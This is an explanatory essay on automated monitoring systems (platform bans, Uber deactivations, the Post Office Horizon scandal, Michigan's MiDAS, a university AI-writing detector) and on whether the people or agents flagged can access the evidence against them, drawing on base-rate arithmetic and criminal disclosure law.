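# Giving monitored people and AI agents access to the evidence against them

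## Monitors, logs and what a challenge needs

Automated monitoring uses software to watch people or AI agents and flag conduct that may break a rule. Social media companies use it on posts, ride-hailing companies on drivers, police forces on suspects, and AI companies on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. When the software flags something, the operator can suspend an account, dismiss a worker, bring a prosecution or stop the agent's task. Usually only the operator has the records behind the decision. Lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about how much of these records the accused should be able to see.

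Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta, which owns both platforms, notified her that it had marked the accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. Hanson knew which rules she was accused of breaking, but Notebookcheck adds from the same reporting that Meta never told her which post had broken them, so she had to defend everything on the accounts. The Next Web calls the ban wrongful, but outsiders can't easily check that because Meta holds the record that would settle it.

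A *monitor* is a system, usually automated, that watches conduct and raises a *flag* when it infers a breach of a rule. A flag is an allegation, not a finding. The *monitored party* is the person or AI agent whose conduct the system watches. The *monitoring body* is the employer, prosecutor, platform or AI company that runs the monitor or acts on its flags. A *sanction* is anything the monitoring body does to the monitored party as a result of a flag. A *false positive* is a flag against conduct that broke no rule. A *one-sided log* is a record of the monitored party's conduct that only the monitoring body can read. Such a log can consist entirely of things the monitored party wrote. Hanson made her own posts, for example, but only Meta knows which of them it counted against her.

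### From raw data to sanction

Monitoring begins with raw data, such as posts, GPS traces, customer ratings or the commands an AI agent has run. The monitored party produced much of this data and may still have copies of some of it, but will rarely have the copy the monitor used. They may never have seen other inputs, such as a complaint from a stranger. A typical monitor turns the data into a score for how likely or how serious a breach is, and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold the monitoring body has chosen. The monitoring body, or the vendor that sold it the system, keeps both the score and the threshold.

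Euronext reports that Uber suspended some drivers when its systems inferred from trip data that they had taken unnecessary detours to inflate fares or had accepted trips they did not intend to complete. A challenge needs information from both sides, because the driver knows why he left the route, while Uber has the recorded route and the inference about his motive.

A person may or may not check a case after a system flags it. Meta says on its website, as quoted by CTV News, that an AI system passes some content to a review team, which makes the final decision. The Dutch data protection authority found no such step at Uber. Its French counterpart, CNIL, describes in *Automated decisions* (2026) a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for suspected fraud and in deactivations for low ratings. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million, partly for the automated decisions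 and partly for telling drivers too little about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed and denies that it ever automated a permanent deactivation.

Human review alone doesn't settle much. Slashdot quotes a BBC report about a man banned from Instagram. A moderator double-checked his case in June and upheld the ban, but at the end of July Instagram wrote to tell him he had done nothing wrong. Any notes the moderator made would have been one more record held by Instagram.

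The sanction that follows may rest on a running tally rather than a single flag. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes Meta's system. The Board is a court-like body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta removes a violating post, notifies the user and may add a strike to the account, depending on the severity and context. Strikes expire after a year. An account that collects enough of them first loses features such as live broadcasting, and Meta disables it if it reaches a further threshold. Severe strikes have a separate threshold. Meta can also disable an account for a single egregious violation. In the case before the Board, the account was close to, but still below, the threshold when internal experts found two posts with a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta disabled the account permanently, and the Board agreed with the ban.

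A Meta user therefore sees only a notice for each removal and perhaps a warning. Meta has the tally, the reviewers' assessments and the reason a case went to experts. If the user appeals, she may be able to add a statement, which may be the only document in the file that she has read.

### Six needs and five ways to fail

To challenge a sanction, the monitored party needs notice of the sanction, the reasons for it, and the evidence behind those reasons. The party also needs a forum, meaning someone with the power to change the decision; a standard of decision, so that both sides know what it takes to win; and a remedy that undoes the damage if the challenge succeeds. The standard also has to cover cases where the monitoring body produces no record. A reviewer may rule for the complainant on that ground alone, which is called a *default decision*.

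*Contestation*, here, means challenging a decision before someone who can change it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability by whether the person has enough information to support a demand that the decision be revoked. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes it in terms of institutions that provide accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. Hanson needs both the file, so that she can make a specific challenge, and a fair-minded judge to hear it.

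Huang and Grote also separate contestability from *recourse*, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. A rejected job applicant might find it useful to learn, for example, that one more internship would have got her an interview. Recourse is almost useless to someone facing a false positive, because she would be advised to stop doing something she never did. Huang and Grote also point out that in contestation the person judged has to find the error, which is a heavy burden for someone without the records.

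*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sorts the ways a challenge can break down into five types. Stewart, an independent researcher, surveyed 168 legal cases over algorithmic decisions, but his taxonomy is an analytical tool, and he does not claim to know which failure is most common. The examples below from users and drivers are mostly their own accounts, so they are better evidence of what people were told than of whether they had broken a rule.

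**Opacity** means that the person does not know why the decision went against her. It covers two of the six needs, notice and reasons, because either can be missing without the other. In *Instagram thinks I’m doing meth*, Elvin (2026) describes views of her Instagram Stories falling from at least 10,000 to around 800. She was not notified, and learned only by asking Meta's AI help tool that Instagram had restricted her account over a Story from July that supposedly promoted drug use. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relates, from Canadian press reports, that Meta shut down the accounts of Jasmine Ault of Toronto in September 2026. She was notified but given no specific reason. Meta said only that her 20-year-old Facebook profile "doesn't follow our rules".

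**Some people are given an explanation without the evidence.** Hanson is one example. Another is Lucia, a 21-year-old Texan in BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Instagram suspended her for just over two weeks under its policy on child sexual exploitation without identifying a post. She could only guess that the cause was a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* covers a survey of New York drivers whom Uber and Lyft had cut off, in many cases citing "customer complaints" and withholding the details. Of the Uber drivers, 74% had ratings of at least 4.8 out of 5 at the time. A high rating doesn't disprove a particular complaint, but a driver can't answer a complaint without knowing the date or the trip.

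People can be given evidence but have nowhere to contest it, as in Stewart's example of a platform that removes content and supplies a timestamp but has no appeal mechanism. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) quotes Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, as writing that users with disabled accounts often cannot appeal, or find the mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable". Users cannot appeal account bans to the Board either, because its charter gives it no authority to hear those appeals. It could decide the bullseye case only because Meta referred it.

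In a **forum without standards**, people can appeal, but nobody has published what would make an appeal succeed, so the reviewer can decide however he likes. The Oversight Board found a similar problem at Meta, whose reviewers had no clear framework for deciding when a safety concern is egregious enough for a permanent ban. Meta also doesn't publish the restrictions it applies to Instagram accounts before disabling them.

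**Standards without remedies.** A person can win a challenge and still see nothing change. In Stewart's example, a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record. The man who received Instagram's apology got his account back, but lost it again, along with his Facebook account, within hours of the BBC asking Meta about his case. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but not his Instagram account.

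Stewart draws these as a pipeline in which every stage depends on the one before, but real procedures can follow a different order. When Elvin asked to see the offending Story, she found that she first had to appeal its removal. She had access to a forum before she had the evidence, so she had to argue her case without knowing what she was defending.

### Why an explanation can be clear and still uncheckable

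An *explanation* is the monitoring body's statement of why it made a decision. *Evidence access* is the ability to inspect the inputs, records or system behaviour that the decision was based on. Stewart illustrates the difference by imagining a person who is told "your risk score was 0.73".

A notice telling a driver that her score was above a threshold of, say, 0.70 is easy to understand and gives a complete explanation. But she would get the same notice if the monitor had mixed her up with another driver of the same name and her own trips would have scored 0.41. She can't find that mistake by reading the notice, because nothing in it depends on whether the inputs were right, so she needs to see the trips that were scored.

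Counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your income were $5,000 higher", are more helpful but have a similar problem. Although they are easy to produce and follow, Huang and Grote argue that they are an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation. Each explanation covers only the one or two facts whose change would reverse the result, and the error may be in any of the others. The organisation also chooses which facts to mention.

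A similar problem arose in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentencing court's use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The defendant knew his score but, as Stewart stresses, not how the tool had weighted its inputs.

Abiri separates two sources of opacity: statistical inference too complex for lay people (and often experts) to follow, and deliberate withholding under trade-secret and intellectual property law. COMPAS may involve both. In the account bans, complexity matters little. Anyone can read an Instagram post, and Lucia could have answered a charge about a photograph by proving her friend's age.

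### What there is to share

"The evidence" is really several different things, and a monitoring body could hand over some and keep others.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What the monitored party could check |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The trips, ratings or login records that the monitor used | Whether the data are accurate, complete and about her |
| The flagged item | The post or trip behind the allegation | Whether it breaks the rule, and what context is missing |
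| Score and threshold | 0.73 against a line of 0.70 | How close the call was |
| Error rates | The share of past flags that proved false | How much weight a flag deserves in general |
| Comparable cases | Similar posts that the platform left up | Whether the body treats like cases alike |
| A chance to test the system | The same post, resubmitted with one detail changed | Which details affect the output |

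Stewart groups the uses of such material under verification, comparison and testing. Which one a person needs depends on what went wrong. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, and The Next Web reports that hackers had seized them. Login records could have cleared her, whereas the flagged item would only have made her look guilty if the hackers had posted something vile.

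Error rates are the easiest evidence to publish and probably the least useful to an individual. Meta's spokesman told the Times that its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper raised. As reported, the figure is relative, so it would fit a drop from 100 wrongful bans to 87 or from 100,000 to 87,000. Even from a full set of error rates, Hanson could not have learned whether her own case was among the mistakes.

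Most of the argument over what to share is between five positions. The most demanding, drawn from criminal procedure, is that the accused should see the evidence that bears on the charge, including whatever helps the defence. In content moderation, reformers more often ask for specific reasons and an outside reviewer, who may see more than the user does. A third position, based on employment and data protection law, is that workers should be able to obtain their own data and have unions or other representatives examine the system for them. Stewart, and more tentatively Huang and Grote, would let the accused submit changed inputs and see whether the output changes, which is called *counterfactual testing*. The fifth position is that some evidence should be withheld because it would teach people how to evade the monitor. A judge, advocate or expert would examine it without the monitored party,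 which is known as *closed review*. Stewart partly agrees, and for fraud detection and national security he would allow access only through licensed representatives.

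## How one-sided logs turn false alarms into sanctions

How much the choice between these positions matters depends on how many flags are false and how many of those survive an appeal. Both numbers can be very large even when the monitor seems accurate. The example below uses invented figures to show why.

### An invented monitor

A company monitors 1,000,000 sessions, each by a different person, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) contain a breach. The monitor catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sessions, so it raises 950 correct flags (95% of 1,000) and 9,990 false ones (1% of 999,000). About 8.7% of the 10,940 flags are correct.

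When breaches are rare, even an accurate monitor can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions. If the share of sessions that contain a breach, which statisticians call the *base rate*, is 1 in 1,000, then out of 100,000 sessions the monitor will correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag about 999.

Now suppose the company sanctions everyone it flags, and everyone appeals. If they can't see the evidence, the innocent can do little except deny the charge, and only 10% of them win, along with 2% of the guilty. If they can see it, 80% of the innocent and 10% of the guilty win, since some of the guilty will find a gap in the record or think of a good excuse.

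| | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people who win | 999 | 7,992 |
| Innocent people still sanctioned | 8,991 | 1,998 |
| Guilty people who win | 19 | 95 |
| Guilty people still sanctioned | 931 | 855 |
| Share of all flags overturned | 9.3% | 73.9% |

Access to the evidence prevents 6,993 wrongful sanctions but also prevents 76 correct ones, a ratio of about 92 to 1. Even with access, 70% of the remaining sanctions fall on innocent people, because the monitor raises more false flags than appeals can correct.

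### Why few reversals can look like accuracy

When those flagged cannot see the evidence against them, the company overturns 9.3% of its flags. A manager who takes a low reversal rate as a sign of accuracy would conclude that about 91% of the flags are correct, when only 8.7% are. The company could not discover this mistake from its own appeal statistics.

The company would overturn 10% of flags if every flag were false and 2% if every flag were correct. The manager would therefore see an apparent accuracy ranging from 90% for a worthless monitor to 98% for a perfect one. With evidence access, the range would be 20% to 90%, which would at least let the company tell a terrible monitor from a decent one.

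The manager's belief can then harm the next person flagged. A company that thinks its monitor is 91% accurate has a reason to cut its review staff or lower the threshold for flagging people. Reviewers who have heard that nine flags in ten are correct will also be harder to persuade, so fewer innocent people will win their appeals and the monitor will look even more accurate. It also looks more accurate when few people appeal. If only one person in ten appealed, the company would overturn 0.9% of its flags and could advertise an accuracy of 99%.

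Most of this depends on the base rate. If 10% of sessions contained a breach and everything else stayed the same, the monitor would raise 95,000 correct flags and 9,000 false ones, so 91% of its flags would be correct. Evidence access would then save 6,300 innocent people from a sanction but let off 7,600 more of the guilty. Someone could still defend that trade by arguing that a wrongful sanction is worse than a missed one, but it is far less favorable than the original 92 to 1. The false positive rate matters about as much. At the original base rate, if the monitor wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent sessions instead of 1%, about 90% of its flags would also be correct.

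The example's most generous assumption is that evidence raises an innocent person's chance of winning an appeal from 10% to 80%. If it raised that chance only to 20%, 7,992 wrongful sanctions would remain. Access would still spare 13 innocent people for each extra guilty person who got off, so it would be justified even with a much weaker effect, as long as most flags are false. The example also covers only one round of appeals, so it leaves out anything the guilty might learn about avoiding the monitor next time.

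### Horizon

Sub-postmasters run many of Britain's post office branches, and from around 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied and supported. Horizon calculated how much money a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office could demand the difference or prosecute the sub-postmaster. A shortfall was a flag, in the terms used here, and it could mean that someone had taken money or that Horizon's total was wrong.

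A sub-postmaster who suspected the total was wrong needed two records to prove it, and Fujitsu held both. One was the audit data, the central record of what had happened on her branch's system. The other was the Known Error Log, in which Fujitsu recorded faults that its support staff had come across. The Post Office could request audit data, but the sub-postmaster had only the reports available at her own branch, which came from the system she was disputing.

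She also couldn't find out whether other branches had the same trouble. According to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office disclosure lessons from a national scandal* (2024), the Post Office failed to disclose that Horizon had faults or that other people had met similar problems. An unexplained shortfall looks like theft, or at best carelessness, until similar shortfalls at dozens of unconnected branches suggest a software fault. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see that pattern.

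Sub-postmasters obtained the Known Error Log through a civil group claim led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates. In *July Compensation Hearings*, a submission to the public inquiry into the scandal, Marshall argues that the log came out only because of the scale and resources of that litigation. He also accuses the Post Office of misusing legal professional privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential, to hide what it knew. In his view, the victims could otherwise have sought redress by 2013. Marshall was arguing as a barrister for some of the victims, but Computer Weekly likewise reports that trial evidence showed the Post Office had known about problems with the system and had not told the sub-postmasters who relied on it.

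The High Court's judgment in that trial, *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), has an appendix listing Horizon's bugs and the years in which branches experienced them. Mr Justice Fraser found that such bugs could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. The Court of Appeal later summarised his findings in *Richard Hawkes & Ors. v Post Office Limited*, saying that the Post Office had not adequately investigated concerns about Horizon, had not fully and accurately disclosed them to the people it was prosecuting, or both.

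In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal then considered the appeals of 42 people whom the Post Office had prosecuted for crimes of dishonesty between 2003 and 2013. It quashed 39 of the convictions on two grounds: that a fair trial had been impossible, and that prosecuting these people had been an affront to the public conscience. According to infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*, the court also concluded that the Post Office's disclosure had been inadequate. The appeals succeeded up to 18 years after the prosecutions. Until then, anyone judging Horizon by its results in court would have counted all 39 convictions as successes.

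### The presumption that computers work

English law made the sub-postmasters' position harder. Between 1984 and 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

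A defendant can rebut the presumption that the software was working without proving that there was a fault. She only has to show that there may have been one, and the other side must then prove that the software was working. But the best evidence of a possible fault is usually a log of known faults, and in the Horizon cases Fujitsu had that log. A sub-postmaster needed it to rebut the presumption, and if she didn't have it, the court could treat Horizon's figures as sound.

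Members of the House of Lords tried twice in early 2026 to change this. *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, covers the first attempt, in February. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69, arguing that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases. She withdrew the amendment and returned in March with a milder one. Computer evidence would be admissible if nobody challenged it or reasonably could; otherwise the court would have to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Prosecutors would not have had to prove in every case that every computer worked.

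She withdrew that amendment too. By then the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, had met its supporters. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, came away believing that Levitt would deal with the problem through court rules. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but complained that this route "leaves in place the absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make her case "without having proper access to the system", as Parallel Parliament records.

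The usual defence of the presumption is practical. Computers produce a large share of the evidence in criminal courts, and most of it is fine. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, noted the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). In March, Arbuthnot had answered this sort of worry by reading out a letter from the minister herself, which described stricter rules in France, Germany and India. Parallel Parliament quotes him as observing that criminal justice in those countries has "not ground to a halt". This is some evidence that stricter rules are workable, although a summary in a letter can't show how strictly courts apply them.

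The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules at that meeting, but only for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Its next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect in October and didn't change the part on hearsay, where the draft would belong. So neither the bill, which is now an Act, nor the new rules removed the presumption.

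Scrapping the presumption might not have saved the sub-postmasters by itself. The Post Office would have had to show that Horizon worked, and would presumably have called witnesses from Fujitsu to say so. Computer Weekly reports that Fraser had "grave concerns" about the evidence of Fujitsu employees and said he would send a dossier to the director of public prosecutions. Defendants would still have needed the Known Error Log to cross-examine Fujitsu's witnesses. And if the Post Office had met a prosecutor's ordinary duty to disclose material that helps the defence, many defendants could have rebutted the presumption.

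The Post Office has since faced similar questions about Capture, an older accounting program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the March debate that when he first raised Capture, the Post Office said it held no information on it, and that campaigners had pieced together how the program worked from people who came forward. The Post Office was nevertheless opposing the first Capture appeal. When the monitoring body has lost its records, or says it has, a right to see them helps little, and the court has to decide which side should lose because the records are missing.

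### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan went further than the Post Office by letting software both flag suspected fraud and decide whether it had occurred. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, processed unemployment claims. It flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and the state found that the system had been wrong in 93% of the cases it reviewed, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

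That 93% doesn't apply to all 53,633 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives figures for a further 28,000 cases. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of them by then, upholding 7,582 and overturning 6,872, a reversal rate of 47.5%. Neither rate is a reliable estimate of the error rate of MiDAS as a whole, but even at the lower one, the agency overturned almost half of the findings it reviewed.

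The agency's figures also show that in 72% of the reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over an entire quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her average wage over the 13 weeks is about $460. An agency that applies this average to every week will conclude that she was earning $460 in weeks when she reported no wages, and will accuse her of fraud. She and her employer have both told the truth, and the error comes from the agency's averaging.

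She could spot the error immediately if someone showed her the calculation. The accusation "You failed to report your earnings" gives her much less to go on, since she knows that she did report them. To prove it, she would need a weekly breakdown of her wages, which the agency itself said it often had difficulty getting from employers. In its review, the agency therefore reversed these findings unless the employer produced the breakdown. This is close to a default decision, and it meant that a missing record no longer counted against the accused.

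Many people never had the chance to argue about wages. Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given the people MiDAS accused adequate or proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Open Minds also reports that only 8% of appeals ended with a finding of fraud.

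The agency's 8% success rate on appeal should have alarmed it. The problem would have looked much smaller if the agency measured reversals as a share of all fraud findings instead of appeals, because people who missed the deadline added no reversals to the count. Bad notice therefore left individuals with no way to contest the finding, and it kept out of the statistics the cases that might have persuaded the agency to switch the system off sooner. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, almost two years after they began.

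### Students and a score they could not see

Australian Catholic University (ACU) used an AI-writing detector from Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism-detection software to universities. The detector estimates the percentage of a text that AI wrote. ACU's 2023 staff guide, *Turnitin AI writing detection tool*, says the percentage appears on a button for staff and "is not visible to students".

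ACU registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents described in Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" but, according to Dataconomy, did not provide others. She also said the university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating.

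Bergin (2025), whose investigation for ABC News brought the cases to light, reports that Madeleine, a nursing student, received an email headed "Academic Integrity Concern" while she was on her final-year placement and applying for graduate jobs. Y94 reports that the investigation into Madeleine lasted six months and that her transcript read "results withheld" in the meantime. This sanction, which may have cost her a graduate job, began long before anyone had decided whether the flag was right.

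Turnitin had warned that its detector might not always be accurate and that universities should not use it as the sole basis for action against a student. But NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating* reports that the case against a student at ACU rested on a single AI-generated report, and that the student had to prove her innocence. Dataconomy adds that the university's integrity officers asked students for extensive documentation, including handwritten material. The university had shifted the burden of proof without changing any rule, because the report was enough to start a case and the student lost unless she produced better evidence. A student who had typed her essay in one sitting and kept no notes might have none.

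AI use among students is common, so the invented example would mislead here if it suggested that nearly all the accused were innocent. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) cites Turnitin data showing that 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI, and that 10% were more than 80% AI-written. These figures postdate the ACU cases and include Turnitin's detection errors, and using some AI is not necessarily a breach. Still, the base rate is probably closer to 10% than to 0.1%, and many of the flags may well have been right.

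A dismissal rate of one in four reveals less about the detector's accuracy than it seems to. Some guilty students will have persuaded the university to dismiss their cases, which would make the detector look worse than it was. Some innocent students will have been unable to prove they hadn't cheated, which would make it look better. Without knowing how many there were of each, ACU couldn't have worked out the detector's error rate from its own case files. It dropped the tool in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

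Showing students the score would have helped them less than the Known Error Log would have helped sub-postmasters. A student already has the essay, but a score such as 84% gives her nothing to check against it. UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, describes a hearing at which the panel asked a student only whether there was any reason their writing "might have come up as AI generated". The student was then told that the panel also knew how unreliable the technology was, and the university dropped the allegation a week later. Neither side could say why the detector had flagged the essay. A record of how the student wrote it, such as a series of saved drafts, would have been far better evidence, but students have to keep that record themselves, before they know that anyone will accuse them.

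## The case for full disclosure, from criminal procedure

Accused students at Australian Catholic University had to find evidence of their own innocence, whereas criminal courts put much of that duty on the accuser. Prosecutors must hand over the evidence they will rely on and any important evidence they hold that helps the defence. Many defence lawyers and evidence scholars want the same duty to apply to machine monitoring, so that anyone with the power to punish a person must show her what the monitor recorded and how it reached its conclusion.

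The main argument for full disclosure is that only the accused knows which detail is wrong. Suppose police suspect a man of a burglary, and his phone's location history includes four minutes at a petrol station across town. The man remembers that his card failed there and that he argued with the cashier, who could give him an alibi. An honest prosecutor could read the whole file and miss that entry among thousands, because its significance depends on a memory she doesn't share. A sub-postmaster reading Horizon's fault log would have had the same advantage over anyone at the Post Office.

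Supporters of full disclosure also distrust the accuser's judgment. A prosecutor preparing for trial already believes that the defendant did it, so she will tend to dismiss an inconsistency as unimportant. Supporters accept exceptions, such as a frightened witness's address, but the side that wants to withhold something has to persuade a judge. Some US states already come close to this with *open-file discovery*, which lets the defence read nearly everything in the prosecutor's file.

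### What prosecutors must already disclose

In 1958 John Brady and Charles Boblit robbed a man in Maryland, and one of them killed him. Brady admitted taking part but said that Boblit was the killer. Brady's lawyer asked for Boblit's statements to the police. Prosecutors showed him several but withheld the one in which Boblit admitted the killing, and Brady was sentenced to death. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate the Constitution if they suppress evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith.

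Later decisions extended this duty to evidence that discredits a prosecution witness and to evidence that only the police have. They also held that withheld evidence is "material" only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome. The prosecutor has to apply that test herself before trial, without knowing what the defence will argue.

Willie Lynch faced this problem in Florida. Undercover officers bought $50 of crack cocaine from a stranger and photographed him, and an analyst ran the photograph through facial recognition software, which returned several possible matches. The police settled on Lynch, who said they had the wrong man. He never saw the other candidates. The jurors compared the officers' picture with Lynch himself, so the case against him didn't depend on the software alone. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), the appeal court rejected his argument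 about disclosure and upheld his conviction, partly because he had not shown that any of the other faces resembled his, which he could not do without the photographs.

Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure sets an easier test. If the defendant asks, the government must let him inspect documents, data and objects it holds that are material to preparing his defence or will be used at trial. It must also hand over the results of scientific tests. For each expert it plans to call, it must provide the expert's opinions, the reasons for them, the expert's qualifications and a list of the cases in which the expert has testified over the previous four years.

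Both rules work best when the evidence is in a government file or comes from a human witness. The vendor of a commercial program often holds its source code, and the government may never have seen it. If nobody testifies as an expert about the program, the defence doesn't get the expert disclosures either. The constitutional right to confront witnesses is also of little use, because American courts generally don't regard a machine as a witness. They are much stricter about statements made by people. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) recounts that the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that a forensic expert may not pass on to the jury what an absent analyst had stated about a drug test.

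European human rights law requires *equality of arms*, which means that neither side should have to present its case at a substantial disadvantage to the other. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Edwards v. the United Kingdom* (1992) that prosecutors must disclose all material evidence for or against the accused. States can restrict disclosure to protect, for example, national security or a witness, but only if the restriction is strictly necessary and the court's procedures compensate for the disadvantage to the accused.

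In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the court applied these ideas to evidence very like a monitor's flag. Turkish courts had convicted Yalçınkaya, a teacher, of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because intelligence data showed that he had used an encrypted messaging app called ByLock. He asked for the raw data and for an independent examination of it. The Turkish courts gave him neither and didn't properly explain why, and the European court found that his trial had been unfair. His worry about errors was reasonable. In December 2017 the Ankara prosecutor's office had announced that other apps had sent 11,480 phone users to ByLock's servers without their knowledge. Someone on that list could have cleared herself if she had been given a sufficiently detailed connection log, but not if she had been told only that she was a ByLock user.

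Equality of arms supports a defendant's access to data more readily than access to the software used to search it. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), prosecutors had used a search program to pick out relevant files from a huge collection seized from a bank. The court thought the defence should in principle have had a chance to help set the search criteria, but it found no violation, partly because the defendants had never formally asked a judge for access. None of these judgments gives a defendant a general right to source code.

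### Four defendants who asked

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing because he couldn't check the weights behind the scores. The vendor, Northpointe, treated those weights as a trade secret.

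The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the accuracy of the public records and his own questionnaire answers, which the score was based on, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It did require future reports to warn judges that the company would not disclose the weights. Even with this warning, nobody in the courtroom can check the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the court itself didn't understand COMPAS well enough. Her colleagues had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief about it.

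Seeing the inputs is less useful than the court assumed if the weights stay secret. The law professor Rebecca Wexler has written about Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record whom the parole board turned down after a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found that an officer had answered one of the questions wrong, but he couldn't get anyone to correct it because he couldn't show how much it had raised his score.

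Martell Chubbs asked for the source code of the software used against him, which was more than Loomis had asked for. California prosecutors had charged him with a 1977 murder because of DNA evidence. One laboratory had estimated that about 1 in 10,000 black Americans would match the sample. Prosecutors then used TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA, which calculated that a match to Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. The trial judge ordered the vendor, Cybergenetics, to produce the source code, and excluded the TrueAllele results when the company refused.

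A California appeal court reversed this decision in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015). It held that the code was a privileged trade secret and that Chubbs had to show specifically why he needed it, not just assert that he needed it to cross-examine the prosecution's expert. The court relied on the company's evidence that scientists could test the program without reading the code and had already published validation studies. The court's reasoning was a serious answer to a vague request, but a defendant can rarely say which part of a program is faulty before he has seen any of it.

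Corey Pickett, whom New Jersey prosecutors charged with murder, made much the same request about the same program. The company offered to let his experts inspect the code on its own terms, which included taking notes by hand. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), unlike in *Chubbs*, the appeal court ordered disclosure of the source code and related documents, such as records of testing and bugs, under a protective order that would stop the experts from sharing them.

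Pickett had stronger evidence of need, because his lawyers could point to mistakes in similar programs. Australian users of STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, had found a coding error that affected 60 criminal cases, apparently only slightly. New York City's laboratory had written a similar program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. After a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered disclosure of its code in 2016, a defence expert found that the program discarded some data in a way its users might not notice. The New Jersey judges didn't know whether TrueAllele had any comparable fault, but they thought Pickett was entitled to check before a court decided that the program was reliable enough for a jury.

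In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), facial recognition software had produced a lead, and the prosecution's case relied on witnesses. After a shop robbery in 2019, New Jersey analysts ran an image of the robber's face through their own system and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York Police Department, which named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses picked him out of a photo array. Arteaga asked which software the New York police had used, how often it made mistakes, how they had edited the image, who else had come up as a candidate and what training the analyst had. He also asked for the source code.

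The prosecution resisted, but the appeal court ordered disclosure. It reasoned that nobody, including the judges, could tell whether the material would help Arteaga until he had received it. This is the opposite of the approach in *Lynch*, and it fits the argument for full disclosure much better. The order also made sense on the facts. A search picks out people who look like the robber, so an eyewitness is unusually likely to misidentify an innocent man it finds. If the software had ranked Arteaga ninth of ten candidates, a jury might have given less weight to the witnesses who chose him.

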